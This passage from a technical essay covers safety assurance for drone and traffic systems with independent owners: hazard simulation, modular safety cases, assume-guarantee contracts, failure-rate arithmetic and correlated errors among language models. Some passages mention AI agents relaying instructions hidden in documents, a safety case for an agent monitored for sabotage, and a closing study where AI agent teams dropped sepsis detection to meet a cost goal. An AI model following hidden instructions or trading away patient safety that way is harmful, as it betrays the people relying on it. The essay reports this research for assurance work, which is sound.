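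A later York project, ASHiCS, instead used an evolutionary search to find dangerous air traffic scenarios. The search repeatedly alters the most dangerous scenarios found so far and keeps the changes that make them worse. Clegg and Alexander, in *Searching air sectors for risk*, judged that even simple traffic scenarios had too many variations for a random or exhaustive search. The SESAR Joint Undertaking's *Final Project Report* (2013) describes the ASHiCS tool as a proof of concept for uncovering hazards that traditional analysis might miss.

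### Missing models and reluctant owners

A simulation can reveal only hazards that its model can produce. If the engineers leave out radio interference between drones, the simulation will never produce an accident caused by it, however many times they run it. Alexander, Alexander-Bown and Kelly separate two questions: whether the search has found every hazard in the model, and whether the model contains every hazard in the real system. More computing power helps answer only the first. They also worry that a detailed model with attractive animation may persuade engineers that a system is safe because no hazards have appeared.

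One approach is to use simulation to look for hazards rather than to confirm safety. If the simulation shows a hazard that doesn't exist in the real systems, engineers lose some time investigating it, while finding a real hazard that nobody had noticed could justify the whole exercise. This is a good use of simulation, but a safety case also needs some reason to believe that no serious hazard is missing, and simulation used this way cannot provide one. Testing the real constituent systems together depends less on a model, but it is expensive and covers far fewer situations.

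Independent ownership strengthens the objection because other owners may withhold information that the model needs. As a partial solution, each owner can run a model of its own system on its own computers and exchange only messages with the rest of the simulation. The other owners can then see how the system behaves without seeing how it works, but they must trust that the model is accurate.

If an owner provides nothing, engineers can try a range of values for whatever they do not know. Suppose the city will not disclose its pedestrian time. The railway could simulate times from 0 to 30 seconds and find that vehicles remain on the tracks whenever the time exceeds 10 seconds. It could then ask the city to confirm that the time never exceeds 10 seconds, which the city might do without revealing anything else. This works only for unknowns that the railway has thought of. If the city's lights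 also have a mode for fire engines that overrides the railway's signal, varying the pedestrian time will not reveal it.

### Governance and management as sources of hazards

Some of the crossing's problems have little to do with equipment. For example, neither owner has to tell the other about a change. *Safer Complex Systems* provides a framework that covers such problems. It comes from Engineering X, an international safety programme that the Royal Academy of Engineering and Lloyd's Register Foundation set up. The framework considers complex systems at the levels of governance, management, and tasks and technology. It also separates controls put in place during design from those that work during operation.

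Used as a checklist for the crossing, the framework would prompt questions such as these:

- Governance: one authority may set the railway's warning time and another the time for pedestrians, but does anyone set the margin between them?
- Management: who has to notify the other owner before changing a timing, and can that owner object?
- Tasks and technology: what do the traffic lights do if the link to the railway fails?
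- Operation: does anyone record how many seconds pass between the last vehicle leaving the tracks and the train arriving?

Answering the last question could reveal a shrinking safety margin before anyone dies, as records of close encounters might have near Reagan National Airport. The framework is much broader than the other methods but less exact. A team could answer all four questions and still not discover that 12 seconds is too long for pedestrians, so the checklist works best alongside a method that examines the actual commands and timings.

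### What changes with AI constituents

Interface analysis and the York method both depend on a list of ways a constituent might misbehave. Nobody can write a complete list for a learned system in advance, because its designers cannot say which inputs will produce a bad output. Guide words still help analysts identify what form an error could take. For example, if the city installs an AI controller that gives slow walkers more time, analysts can ask what happens when the green light comes late, but they may be unable to say how late it could be or what would cause the delay. A simple timer that overrides the AI after 8 seconds would restore a firm limit on the delay, provided pedestrians also get a safe way to finish crossing.

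Language models add another problem because their messages may be free text. Redmond's search works because every message has an agreed name and a limited set of faults. An agent that negotiates in ordinary language might make a promise it can't keep or pass on an instruction hidden in a document, and fault types such as "late" and "omission" cover neither. Faulkner and Nicholson (2023), in *Challenges in Safety Mitigation and Assurance of Multi-agent Complex Systems*, expect software agents to take over roles that people have filled in such systems. German, Mitchell and Brownsword (2017), in *The "rise of the machine"*, warned that automation may eventually remove skilled people from positions of control. Those people may have been stopping errors that hazard analyses didn't list.

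AI also weakens the assumption that deviations are independent, as the crowding in the traffic game suggests. If three companies' vehicles use one supplier's model, all three may be nearly as likely to deviate at once as one is to deviate at all, yet the York threshold could exclude that case from the simulation.

Since 2025, researchers have tried several ways to adapt hazard analysis to these problems. In *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025), Simon Mylius applied STPA to advanced AI, starting from a published sketch of a safety case for an AI agent that its developer monitors for sabotage. Mylius found that STPA could identify causes that a less structured analysis might miss. It also lets analysts ask which commands would be dangerous without first explaining why the model would give them. However, in the example, one developer had authority over the whole arrangement.

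The Gradient Institute published a guide in 2025 that uses six patterns of failure in groups of agents instead of a list of component faults. For example, agents built on similar models can fail together, and agents can adopt each other's mistaken views. The guide recommends testing in stages, starting with simulation and gradually moving closer to real use. It too assumes that an organisation controls all the agents it tests.

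A third approach is to put the actual AI model into the simulation, as Ezaki and colleagues did with their commuters. Engineers then don't have to guess how the AI will behave, and the simulation can produce deviations that nobody listed. This addresses part of the objection to simulation, but its builders still choose the roads, messages and incentives. Another owner's agent will also have private instructions, so a simulation with the right model and the wrong instructions could miss a hazard like the jam in the traffic game.

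## Dividing the safety case among owners

After engineers find a hazard between two systems, someone has to argue that it is under control, and often no single owner can. At the level crossing, the railway can vouch for its warning time, but only the city can show that its traffic lights get cars off the tracks before the train arrives. In a modular safety case, each owner argues for its own part and cites claims that other owners support.

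Suppose two delivery companies, Heron and Swift, fly drones over the same suburb. Each drone has a learned collision-avoidance component, which decides when and how to turn away from other drones. A third company runs a traffic-information service, which tracks every drone with ground sensors and sends each operator the positions of the other operator's drones. When two drones meet, the one that took off later has to give way. All three companies would like to claim that the drones never come within 30 metres of each other, but none can show this alone.

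### Modules, citations and agreements

Kelly (2001) developed the approach in *Concepts and Principles of Compositional Safety Case Construction* for aircraft whose programs can move between shared computers. Writing a new safety case for every possible arrangement would have cost far too much, so Kelly divided the safety case into modules, each with its own claims, argument and evidence. Each module's interface lists the claims others may rely on, the evidence, the conditions under which the claims hold, and any claims the module needs from elsewhere.

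Heron's module, much shortened, might look like this:

- Main claim: a Heron drone that has to give way stays at least 30 metres from the other drone.
  - Claim 1: the collision-avoidance component chooses a safe turn in time if its traffic data are fresh. Evidence: simulations and flight trials.
  - Claim 2: the drone carries out the turn. Evidence: tests of the motors and controls.
  - Claim 3: the traffic data are fresh. Support: the traffic service's module.

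Engineers who use the Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), a common way of drawing safety arguments, call a citation like claim 3 an "away goal". Under the SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's *GSN Community Standard* (2021), an engineer who cites an away goal also asserts that the other owner's conditions are consistent with the engineer's own. If the service's claim covers only drones below 100 metres and Heron flies at 110, Heron can't use the claim, even though it is true.

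Kelly proposes that before joining two modules, engineers match the claims one needs with the claims the other supports, compare their conditions and evidence, and check that every cited item exists. The owners then record the match in an agreement. (Kelly calls this record a contract, but that term also refers to paired assumptions and guarantees.) If an owner later rewrites its argument but still supports the same claims under the same conditions, the other modules don't need to change.

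A consortium of aerospace companies tried this on an aircraft system, with funding from the UK Ministry of Defence. *Safety Case Composition Using Contracts*, by Fenn, Hawkins and colleagues, reports that the companies had trouble with Kelly's table for agreements, partly because it had no room to explain why one claim supported another. They proposed writing each agreement as a short argument instead, and the GSN standard now includes this option.

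Comparing conditions was harder, and Fenn and colleagues call it "extremely problematic". One module's conditions might refer to operating system modes that another module's developers have never heard of. The consortium settled for checking whether the cited claim gives the needed support under the conditions of the claim it supports, and whether both sets of conditions can be true at once. These were experienced companies working on one aircraft for one customer, so competitors with no common customer will probably find the comparison harder still.

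Competitors also need to keep some information secret. The GSN standard allows an owner to publish a narrow interface that hides how its argument works, provided that the interface includes every condition attached to the published claims. Heron could therefore publish its main claim without describing its software. Fenn and colleagues add that only a module's owner should be able to make one of its claims public, so anyone assembling the whole case who needs a private claim has to ask the owner for it.

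Kelly warns that the overall safety case needs modules about combinations and interactions as well as modules for the individual systems. For example, a Heron drone might turn away from a Swift drone and into the path of a third. An aircraft manufacturer can write the module for such cases, but in the suburb nobody has that job unless the companies or a regulator assign it. Bate and Kelly (2003) point out that modular arguments also depend on an architecture that engineers have designed for properties such as independence, but nobody designed the suburb's airspace to keep one company's drones from affecting another's.

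### Assuring a part before its setting is known

Car makers buy many parts from suppliers who do not know which vehicles will use them. The industry's safety standard for electronics and software, ISO 26262, requires an argument that the safety requirements are complete and that evidence shows the product meets them, as Rivett (2018) explains in *Automotive Mechatronic Safety Argument Framework*. A supplier can't finish that argument without a vehicle, so the standard lets suppliers develop a "safety element out of context". The supplier assumes a setting, such as a range of temperatures and a maximum delay in the signals the part receives, and shows that the part is safe in that setting. The company that installs the part must then check that the real vehicle matches the assumptions.

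Šljivo and Gallina tested a related method on a wheel loader, a construction vehicle. They described the behaviour of a safety component, which engineers had developed in isolation, using pairs of assumptions and guarantees with supporting evidence. They then used these pairs to generate parts of a safety argument that could be reused in the loader's safety case.

The traffic service could work in the same way, stating its assumptions before it knows who its customers will be. But a wheel loader has a manufacturer who must check a supplier's assumptions before selling the machine. Contracts have mostly developed in such supply chains. *Compositional Contract Abstraction for System Design* (Benveniste, Nickovic and Henzinger, 2014) describes a company that subcontracts parts of a design and wants them to fit together afterwards. Heron and Swift, however, do not supply anyone who assembles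 the suburb's traffic.

### How contracts combine

A contract is a pair (*A*, *G*), in which *A* is what a component assumes of its surroundings and *G* is what it guarantees. To calculate with contracts, engineers treat each of these as a set of behaviours. A behaviour is a full record of one possible day, with every position, message and time. *A* contains all the behaviours in which the assumption is true, and *G* all those in which the guarantee is. A component *M* is also a set, containing every behaviour that is possible with that component in place. In the standard definition, which *Pacti* (2023) uses, the component meets its contract when

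*A* ∩ *M* ⊆ *G*.

In words, whenever the assumption is true and the component is working as built, the guarantee is true as well.

The three companies might publish these contracts:

| Owner | Assumes | Guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic service | At most 50 drones are over the suburb | Operators' position data are at most 3 seconds old |
| Heron | Position data are at most 2 seconds old | A Heron drone that has to give way stays at least 30 m from the other drone |
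| Swift | Position data are at most 4 seconds old | A Swift drone that has to give way stays at least 30 m from the other drone |

Combining contracts takes two steps. The first is to write each guarantee so that it counts as kept whenever the assumption is false: *G*′ = *G* ∪ ¬*A*, where ¬*A* means every behaviour outside *A*. This changes nothing about which components meet the contract. The second step produces a single contract for the pair:

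- *G* = *G*₁′ ∩ *G*₂′
- *A* = (*A*₁ ∩ *A*₂) ∪ ¬(*G*₁′ ∩ *G*₂′)

The first line means that both guarantees must hold. The second line lets one party's guarantee discharge another's assumption. As *A Model for Probabilistic Reasoning on Assume/Guarantee Contracts* (2008) explains, a behaviour satisfies the combined assumption if it satisfies both original assumptions or if the combined guarantees rule it out. The outside world therefore has to satisfy only the assumptions that the parties do not satisfy for each other.

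If there are at most 50 drones over the suburb and the service keeps its guarantee, its data are at most 3 seconds old. Swift can tolerate data up to 4 seconds old, so its assumption is then always true, and the pair doesn't need to state it. Together they can promise that Swift's drones give way in time as long as there are at most 50 drones. Neither company controls that number, so it remains an assumption about the outside world.

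Adding Heron exposes a mismatch between its assumption that data are at most 2 seconds old and the service's guarantee, which allows data 3 seconds old on a day with 40 drones. On such a day, the service keeps its guarantee, and Heron keeps its contract whatever its drones do, because its assumption is false. The combined guarantees don't rule this day out, so the 2-second requirement remains among the assumptions of the whole system. Nobody outside can meet that requirement, because the data pass between two of the three companies.

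The missing second matters because local rules allow drones to fly at 20 metres per second. Heron's component keeps 70 metres from the last reported position of another drone, enough for two seconds of movement (40 metres) and 30 metres of separation. In three seconds the other drone can travel 60 metres, which leaves 10 metres of separation.

The service could promise data at most 2 seconds old, or Heron could keep 90 metres away and tolerate data 3 seconds old. Either company would then replace its contract with a stricter one. *Composition and Merging of Assume-Guarantee Contracts Are Tensor Products* (2024) describes an ordering in which a stricter contract guarantees at least as much and assumes no more. Swift's contract would not have to change.

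A mismatch is milder than incompatibility. *A Generic Model of Contracts for Embedded Systems* (2007) defines components as incompatible if every possible environment violates at least one of their assumptions. The service may often deliver data in one second, and Heron's drones would then be safe. The mismatch might appear only when the sensors are busy, which makes it harder to find by testing.

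Three contracts are easy to compare by eye, but larger sets need software. *Computing GR(1) Assume-Guarantee Contracts* (2026) describes the main task as eliminating the internal quantities that connect the components, such as the age of the data, so that the combined contract refers only to the outside world. When software can't eliminate an assumption about an internal quantity, engineers should look for a mismatch like Heron's.

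Contracts also leave a gap when an assumption fails. If the service goes down, a Heron drone could collide with something without breaking its contract. *Extending Rely-Guarantee thinking to handle Real-Time Scheduling* (2023) describes nested obligations, in which different assumptions lead to different guarantees. Heron could add a fallback guarantee that a drone with data older than 2 seconds will slow down and land at the nearest clear site. That guarantee needs its own evidence and has its own assumptions, such as that a clear site is within reach.

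### Assumptions nobody wrote down

Combining safety case modules compares only what their owners have written down. In 1996, the first Ariane 5 rocket broke up about 40 seconds into its flight sequence. Its guidance software, reused from Ariane 4, failed when a number related to the rocket's horizontal speed grew too large for the space reserved for it. The number had stayed small enough on Ariane 4 because that rocket was slower early in its flight. Kelly uses the accident to argue that a module's interface should show every condition in the module's argument, including those several levels down.

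Ariane's engineers could have written their assumption down, because they had decided that the number needed no protection. A learned component may depend on assumptions that nobody chose. Suppose Heron trained its collision avoidance on recordings in which drones with right of way kept a steady height. Swift's drones drop steeply to deliver parcels, and Heron's component might steer underneath one as it comes down. The assumption of level flight would have come from the recordings without anyone at Heron choosing it, and Heron's trials would not have revealed it if they used similar traffic.

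Heron and Swift could exchange recordings and test their components on each other's flights. This would probably catch the steep descents. It would be less likely to catch behavior that appears only when the two components react to each other, because a recorded drone can't react to the component being tested.

### Circular reliance

Two modules can cite each other without making the argument circular. Heron relies on the traffic service for fresh data, and the service may rely on Heron's claim that its drones' radios do not jam the sensors. Kelly notes that such citations may belong to separate parts of the argument. The GSN standard allows them as long as the combined argument is not circular.

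A real circle arises when two claims depend on each other. Suppose there were no local speed limit, and Heron promised to stay below 20 metres per second if Swift did, and Swift promised the same if Heron did. An engineer might cross out each assumption because the other company guarantees it, and conclude that both will stay below that speed. But if both fly faster, both assumptions are false and neither company has broken its contract. The composition rule avoids this error because the combined guarantee is only that either both companies stay below 20 metres per second or neither does.

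The circularity is harmless if each company promises to keep its drone below the limit for the next second, provided that the other company's drone has stayed below it in every second so far. Both drones start at rest, so both promises apply in the first second. If both companies keep their promises in that second, the promises also apply in the next one, and so on for the rest of the flight, so neither company can be the first to exceed the limit without breaking its promise.

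Mathematicians call this argument induction. *Modular Control Plane Verification via Temporal Invariants* (2022) applies the same idea to computer networks, where adding time to the assumptions puts them in an order and so prevents circular reasoning. The argument also depends on its starting point. *Automated Synthesis of Controllers for Search and Rescue from Temporal Logic Specifications* (2013) requires that both components be able to meet their guarantees from the first moment. If Heron's drone were already speeding when the agreement began, the argument would fail at its first step.

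Induction of this kind works for promises that something bad will not happen, because a breach occurs at a definite moment, but it does not work in the same way for promises that something good will happen eventually. Suppose two drones are hovering beside a shared landing pad, and each will move aside eventually if the other does. Both could hover until their batteries ran out without either breaking its promise at any particular moment. *Symbolic construction of GR(1) contracts for synchronous systems with full information* (2015) traces the development of proof rules for such promises, including one by McMillan that permits some circular reasoning. For Heron and Swift, it is simpler to set an unconditional deadline, so that the drone that arrived later moves aside within ten seconds, whatever the other does.

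### Words that owners read differently

Suppose the service agrees to provide data at most 2 seconds old, so the contracts now match. The service measures the data's age from when its computer publishes a position, but Heron measures it from when the sensors detected the drone, a second earlier. The data can therefore be 3 seconds old by Heron's measure, and the separation is back to 10 metres.

Composing the contracts will not reveal this error, because both use the same words. *Compositional Cyber-Physical Systems Theory* (2021) notes that standard composition connects two contracts only if their variables match in both name and type. But variables with the same name can still mean different things, and an agreed vocabulary can hide the disagreement. The companies would do better to define the age of data by a measurement, such as the time from detection by a sensor to arrival at the drone.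 They could then fly a drone along a known path and compare the received positions with the true ones.

For AI components, the trouble extends to the claims themselves. In *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) observe that teams may understand a term such as "robustness claim" in substantially different ways. Heron might call its collision avoidance robust because it copes with rain, while Swift might use the word for a component that copes with false sensor readings. Lee and colleagues propose a common classification of claims, arguments and evidence, which would help owners notice such differences. Owners would still have to agree on the conditions each component must handle, such as how much rain.

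### Guarantees that hold only with some probability

Heron has so far promised that its drones will always give way in time, but no test of a learned component can support that promise. At best, Heron can estimate how often the component succeeds, which will depend on conditions such as light and weather.

Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, describe a kind of contract for this problem. (This Kelly is Jessica Kelly of the Fraunhofer Institute for Cognitive Systems, not the author of the modular approach.) Engineers divide the conditions of use into situations, such as "clear, daytime" and "foggy, dawn or dusk". The contract's assumptions are estimates of how likely each situation is, and its guarantee is a separate estimate of success in each one. Engineers update these estimates with results from tests or operation. If they can't tell which situation a result came from, they divide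 it among the possible situations according to how likely each is. For example, if they are 80% sure that a failure happened in fog, they count 0.8 of a failure for fog and 0.2 for the alternative.

The estimate for a situation includes an uncertainty, which measures how little is known about the situation. If engineers start with no opinion either way, then after *r* successes and *s* failures the expected success rate is (*r* + 1)/(*r* + *s* + 2) and the uncertainty is 2/(*r* + *s* + 2). With no data, the expected success rate is 50% and the uncertainty is 100%. More data reduce the uncertainty, whether the results are good or bad.

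Herd and colleagues tried the method on a program that detects people in pictures of road traffic:

| Situation | People detected | People missed | Expected success rate | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All pictures together | 16,101 | 8,549 | 65.3% | 0.01% |
| Clear, daytime | 2,758 | 1,484 | 65.0% | 0.05% |
| Rainy, night | 218 | 157 | 58.1% | 0.5% |
| Foggy, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 25.0% | 8.3% |

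Anyone who saw only the first row would conclude that the program finds about two people in three and have no reason to avoid foggy mornings. The last row covers only 22 people, so the true rate could be well above or below 25%, but the result is still strong evidence that fog makes the program worse. If detections were independent and each had a 65.3% chance of success, the program would find five or fewer of 22 people less than once in 10,000 trials. Some of the 22 people may have appeared in the same picture, which would weaken this evidence somewhat.

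Herd and colleagues can also combine the situations into one overall figure, weighted by how often each occurs. This figure matches the simple total of 65.3%, but its uncertainty is about 21 times as large because it includes the uncertainty about rare situations. An operator could use the separate figures for each situation to decide to ban flights in fog or to collect more data on them.

The method has limits that matter for drones. Ten conditions with two values each would produce 1,024 situations, many of them with almost no data. The method gives no estimate for a situation that nobody defined. It counts a missed person far away the same as one directly ahead, and it gives old results the same weight as new ones, even if the component's performance has drifted. Wrong labels can make a dangerous situation look better than it is. When Herd and colleagues deliberately labeled some clear-day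 results as foggy dawn, the estimate for foggy dawn rose.

Dividing a safety case among owners also requires combining the evidence for several components. Herd and colleagues suggest that one component's guarantees could serve as evidence for the next component's assumptions, but they test a single component and leave composition across several to future work. Under the set rule, a guarantee that data will nearly always be fresh does not satisfy an assumption that they always are, so Heron would need to know what its component does with the occasional stale position. The owners would also have to sort their results by the same situations. If Heron uses "fog" and Swift uses visibility in metres, nobody can match their figures. Even if the situations match, multiplying the companies' failure probabilities would be wrong if the same fog causes both components to fail.

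### Who checks the agreements

An agreement between owners needs three separate checks. Someone has to check that each component meets its own contract, using private evidence such as Heron's flight trials. Someone has to check that the contracts fit together, which requires only the published contracts and clear definitions. Someone also has to check the remaining assumptions about the outside world, such as the limit of 50 drones. *Extending Rely-Guarantee thinking to handle Real-Time Scheduling* says that the people who decide to deploy the system in a particular place should review and approve the assumptions about physical components.

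How far anyone can carry out these checks depends on the type of system of systems. The following assignments are inferences from the powers each type provides.

In a directed arrangement, one group might own Heron, Swift and the traffic service. Its safety office could read all three modules in full, write the missing module about interactions and ground the drones until the contracts fit. The danger is that nobody uses these powers, as happened in the Black Hawk case.

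An acknowledged arrangement might be a city programme with a manager but separate owners. The manager could keep a register of contracts and combine them after every revision. If this revealed the mismatch over the age of data, the manager could not order the service to buy faster sensors, but could leave Heron out of the programme until one side revised its contract.

In a collaborative arrangement, the owners have to check each other. Shared software can compare their contracts, much as American drone companies already test their traffic services against each other. Finding someone to inspect the evidence behind each guarantee is harder, because Heron will not want Swift's engineers to read its trial results. An independent assessor could read both companies' evidence in confidence and report only whether it supports the published claims. The owners would have to pay the assessor and agree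 in advance to act on a bad report. Where operators need a regulator's approval to fly, the regulator could require both.

A virtual arrangement has no agreements to check. If hobbyists fly over the same suburb, Heron has to make its own contract less demanding, for example by fitting its drones with sensors that detect aircraft the traffic service has missed.

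## Combining evidence and testing the whole

Even if Heron, Swift and the traffic service have compatible contracts and good test results for their own parts, somebody still has to combine those results into a safety claim about the suburb where Heron's and Swift's drones fly. The arithmetic is simple, but it is valid only under conditions that none of the three can check alone.

### Adding up failure rates

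Suppose a failure of any of the three parts can cause a collision, and each part fails on at most 1 flight in 10,000. The chance that at least one part fails on a given flight is then at most the sum, 3 in 10,000. This bound holds even if the failures are related, because overlap between them only lowers the total. The whole system may therefore miss a target of 1 in 10,000 even if each part meets it.

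Aviation engineers avoid this by setting a target for the whole function and dividing it. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) gives the example of a system that warns pilots when their taxiing aircraft approaches a no-entry sign. The warning is allowed to fail at most once in 1,000 flight hours. After dividing this allowance among the causes of failure, the engineers allow the learned sign detector 4 failures in 10,000 flights. They expect an aircraft to pass two signs per flight, so they halve that figure for each sign. They can divide the allowance themselves because they are designing the whole system. Heron, Swift and the traffic service would have to negotiate, and each would prefer the others to take the strictest share.

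Adding up the parts' failure rates also leaves out any harm that occurs without a failure. For example, the mismatch over the age of Heron's data could bring two drones too close together even when every part meets its specification.

The rates can change when the surroundings do. Pai points out that a trained model that has stopped learning always gives the same response to the same input. Its failure rate is the total frequency of the inputs it gets wrong, so it depends on both the model and its surroundings. Suppose Heron's component normally fails on one flight in 100,000, but on one in 100 when a Swift drone descends steeply nearby. If such descents affect one flight in 1,000, the overall rate is about 2 in 100,000. If Swift wins more customers and the descents affect one flight in 50, the rate rises to about 21 in 100,000, twice the limit, even though nobody has changed any software.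 Heron's old test results are still accurate for the traffic in which Heron collected them.

### How many flights a claim needs

As with the driverless shuttle, *n* trials without a failure only support a claim that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. A claim of less than 1 failure in 10,000 flights therefore needs about 30,000 flights without a failure. If the two companies make 500 flights a day between them, that takes two months.

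However, those flights are evidence about one configuration. If each of the three companies updates its part monthly, on different dates, a new configuration begins about every ten days. Each one lasts about 5,000 flights, which can support a rate of only 6 in 10,000. The companies could combine flights from several configurations, but they would first need reason to believe the updates did not affect safety.

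They can get the same evidence faster by testing only close encounters. Suppose that drones from the two companies come close together on only one flight in 200, and that they can collide only then. The 30,000 flights would include just 150 such encounters. The companies would have to stage these together, but they could complete 150 at a test site within ten days. A clean record would support a failure rate of at most 2% per encounter. Multiplied by one encounter in 200 flights, that gives the same 1 in 10,000. This works only if the staged encounters resemble the real ones in speed, weather and angle, and the figure of one in 200 needs evidence of its own.

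### Safeguards that share a cause

Adding a second safeguard seems to be an easier way to achieve a low failure rate. Suppose Heron fits its drones with cameras that can detect other drones when the traffic data are wrong, and that the data and the cameras each fail in one encounter in 1,000. If the failures are independent, both fail in one encounter in a million.

Now suppose that 5% of each safeguard's failures come from a cause that disables both, such as fog that hides a drone from the cameras and from the service's ground sensors. Each safeguard fails in one in 1,000 encounters, so this common-cause failure alone disables both in 5 in 100,000, about 50 times the rate calculated for independent failures. Making each safeguard ten times more reliable would make joint failures 100 times rarer if they were independent, but only about ten times rarer here if the shared proportion stayed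 at 5%.

The proportion of shared failures is hard to measure, because the two safeguards would fail together only about three times in 60,000 encounters. Engineers therefore usually look for shared causes in the design, such as a common power supply. This is harder when the safeguards have different owners. Heron may not know whether the traffic service buys its detection software from the company that supplies Heron's cameras, and that company may have promised both customers confidentiality.

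### Correlated errors between AI models

Research on language models since 2025 suggests that buying AI from different suppliers does less to solve the problem than one would expect.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked at random among the three wrong answers. Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did more accurate models, even across companies. Some of this agreement probably occurs because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. That makes little difference for safety, because an input that misleads both models is itself a shared cause of failure.

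Voting may therefore add little. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. On 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, but it was often outvoted. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found that GPT and Claude models shared some confident errors, though it compared them on only 46 questions.

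None of these percentages can replace the 5% in the drone calculation. The 60% covers only questions that both models got wrong, whereas Heron needs to know how often one safeguard fails when the other has failed. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) comes closer by taking all pairs of answers in which at least one model is wrong and measuring the share in which both give the same wrong answer. This is still too narrow, because two safeguards that fail in different ways also leave the drone unprotected.

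Software experiments have tested more directly whether separately written programs fail independently. In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson reported an experiment in which 27 programmers separately wrote the same missile-defence program. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than independence would predict. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with 69 combinations of coding tool, AI model and programming language. Of the resulting programs, 48 passed the 200 acceptance tests. When these 48 were run on a million random inputs, at least two failed together on 429 of them, compared with about 115 expected under independence.

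Many of the failures came from one geometry mistake. The programs had to find the smallest circle that contains three points, but several calculated the circle that passes through all three, which is larger when the points form an obtuse triangle. The same mistake appeared across different tools and programming languages. If Heron and Swift both use AI agents to write the geometry in their collision-avoidance software, they could get the same fault from different suppliers.

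Ron and colleagues still found that voting helped. Groups of three programs that decided by majority failed on an average of 131 inputs, compared with 387 for single programs. But more than half of the single-program average came from one bad program that failed 10,469 times, and two better programs could usually outvote it. Voting helped much less against the shared mistakes, and the worst groups of three still failed on 419 inputs.

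*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) tested a wider range of tasks, using 12 models and 224 programming problems. Voting among five programs raised average reliability from 88% to 91%, which was 44% of the gain that independent failures would have allowed. When all five programs came from the same model, that share was 24%. Changing the instructions to the models made almost no difference. Failures also overlapped more on unusual inputs, such as the largest values a problem allowed. This is a problem for safeguards, which people add mainly for unusual conditions.

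Correlated errors can also affect the evidence. When Kim and colleagues used one model to mark another's answers, the marking model overrated models less accurate than itself, partly because it marked shared mistakes as correct. If Heron uses an AI model to decide which simulated encounters were safe, the model could count some failures as successes for the same reason.

These studies cover exam questions and short programs, so Heron can't use them to estimate how often two drone detectors fail together. But given their results, a company that multiplies two failure rates should have to show why the failures are independent, and using different suppliers is a weak reason.

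### Three ways to test together

Joint testing means testing constituents of different owners together, under conditions close to use. For the drones, the companies could do it in three ways, which differ in how much of the real system takes part:

| Method | What takes part | What it can show | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated counterpart | Heron's real software and a model of Swift's drones | How Heron's software responds to the behaviour in the model, over many runs | Behaviour that the model leaves out, and Swift's later updates |
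| Shared test environment | All three companies' current software, connected to one simulated sky | Mismatched messages, delays, and reactions between the companies' software | Physical effects that the simulation lacks, such as radio interference |
| Joint flight trial | Real drones and sensors at a test site | Physical effects, and whether the simulations were accurate | Rare events, because the companies can fly relatively few encounters |

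Heron can use a simulated counterpart without much help, but the result depends on who built it. If Heron builds the model from Swift's contract, the simulated drone will always keep the contract, so the test can't show what happens when the real one breaks it. The model may also leave out Swift's steep descents, which the contract doesn't mention. A model from Swift would probably include them, but Heron would have to trust Swift to keep it up to date.

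In a shared test environment, each company's software can react to the others. Suppose that Heron's and Swift's components both turn away from an approaching drone. When their drones meet, each may respond to the other's turn with another turn, and the two could keep turning into each other's path. Yet each component might handle a drone on a fixed course well. The shared environment is also the easiest place to test the next update before its release.

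Flight trials are partly a way to check the simulation. If the simulation predicts that two drones will pass 35 metres apart, but trials show that its predictions are often wrong by 10 metres, it can't support a claim that drones stay at least 30 metres apart. If the errors are closer to 1 metre, the companies have a better reason to rely on the simulation for the thousands of encounters they will never test in flight.

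The number of combinations to test grows quickly as companies join. Ten drone operators form 45 pairs. If each operator runs both an old and a new version of its software during an update, each pair has four combinations of versions, or 180 in total. Testing every pair would still not cover encounters among drones from three different operators, and ten operators form 120 groups of three.

### When nobody can test the whole

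Heron can't run Swift's software without permission. Swift has commercial reasons to refuse, including that a failed test could help Heron win Swift's customers. The traffic service has every drone's position but not the reason it turned. Each company can therefore test its own part thoroughly while nobody tests the combination. If hobbyists also fly drones over the suburb, no agreement between the three companies will bring those drones into the test.

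Reid and colleagues warn that interactions between agents can produce failures that no single organisation's controls can address. They also say that the controls they recommend depend on solving open problems, including how to evaluate multi-agent systems. An agreement among owners can require them to test their current software in a neutral environment, but they would still lack a proven method for deciding how much testing is enough.

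A neutral host could solve part of the problem by letting each company connect its software remotely, keep its code private and receive only the results of encounters involving its own drones. The host would see all the results and would need the authority to publish a failure or block an update. Otherwise, the companies could learn about a dangerous combination and keep flying.

Without such a host, the companies can honestly report results for their own parts and for any pairs they have tested, but they should describe the untested combinations as unknown. A long record of safe flights slowly reduces that uncertainty, but each update can raise it again.

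### Teams of agents with a common goal

In the laboratory, researchers can run the same AI model on the same task, alone and in a group, and see whether its good behaviour carries over to the group. This comparison is nearly impossible to make over a real suburb.

Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, asked AI agents to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In some runs one agent worked alone, and in others a manager agent divided the work among eight coders. The researchers ran most combinations of model and arrangement about 30 times and tested each program on 100 patient records, 28 of them sepsis cases.

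The task had two goals that conflicted by design. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 per patient. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500, so even a perfect selection of 27 patients for treatment would cost an average of $1,445 per patient. The agents therefore had to choose which goal to meet.

With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the teams' programs than for the single agent's. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and about 1 point for the less capable Sonnet 4.6. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, the gap was 3 points for Mythos Preview and 12 to 17 points for the other four models. An operator who had seen only the news result, or had only tested the model alone, would have had no warning of the sepsis result.

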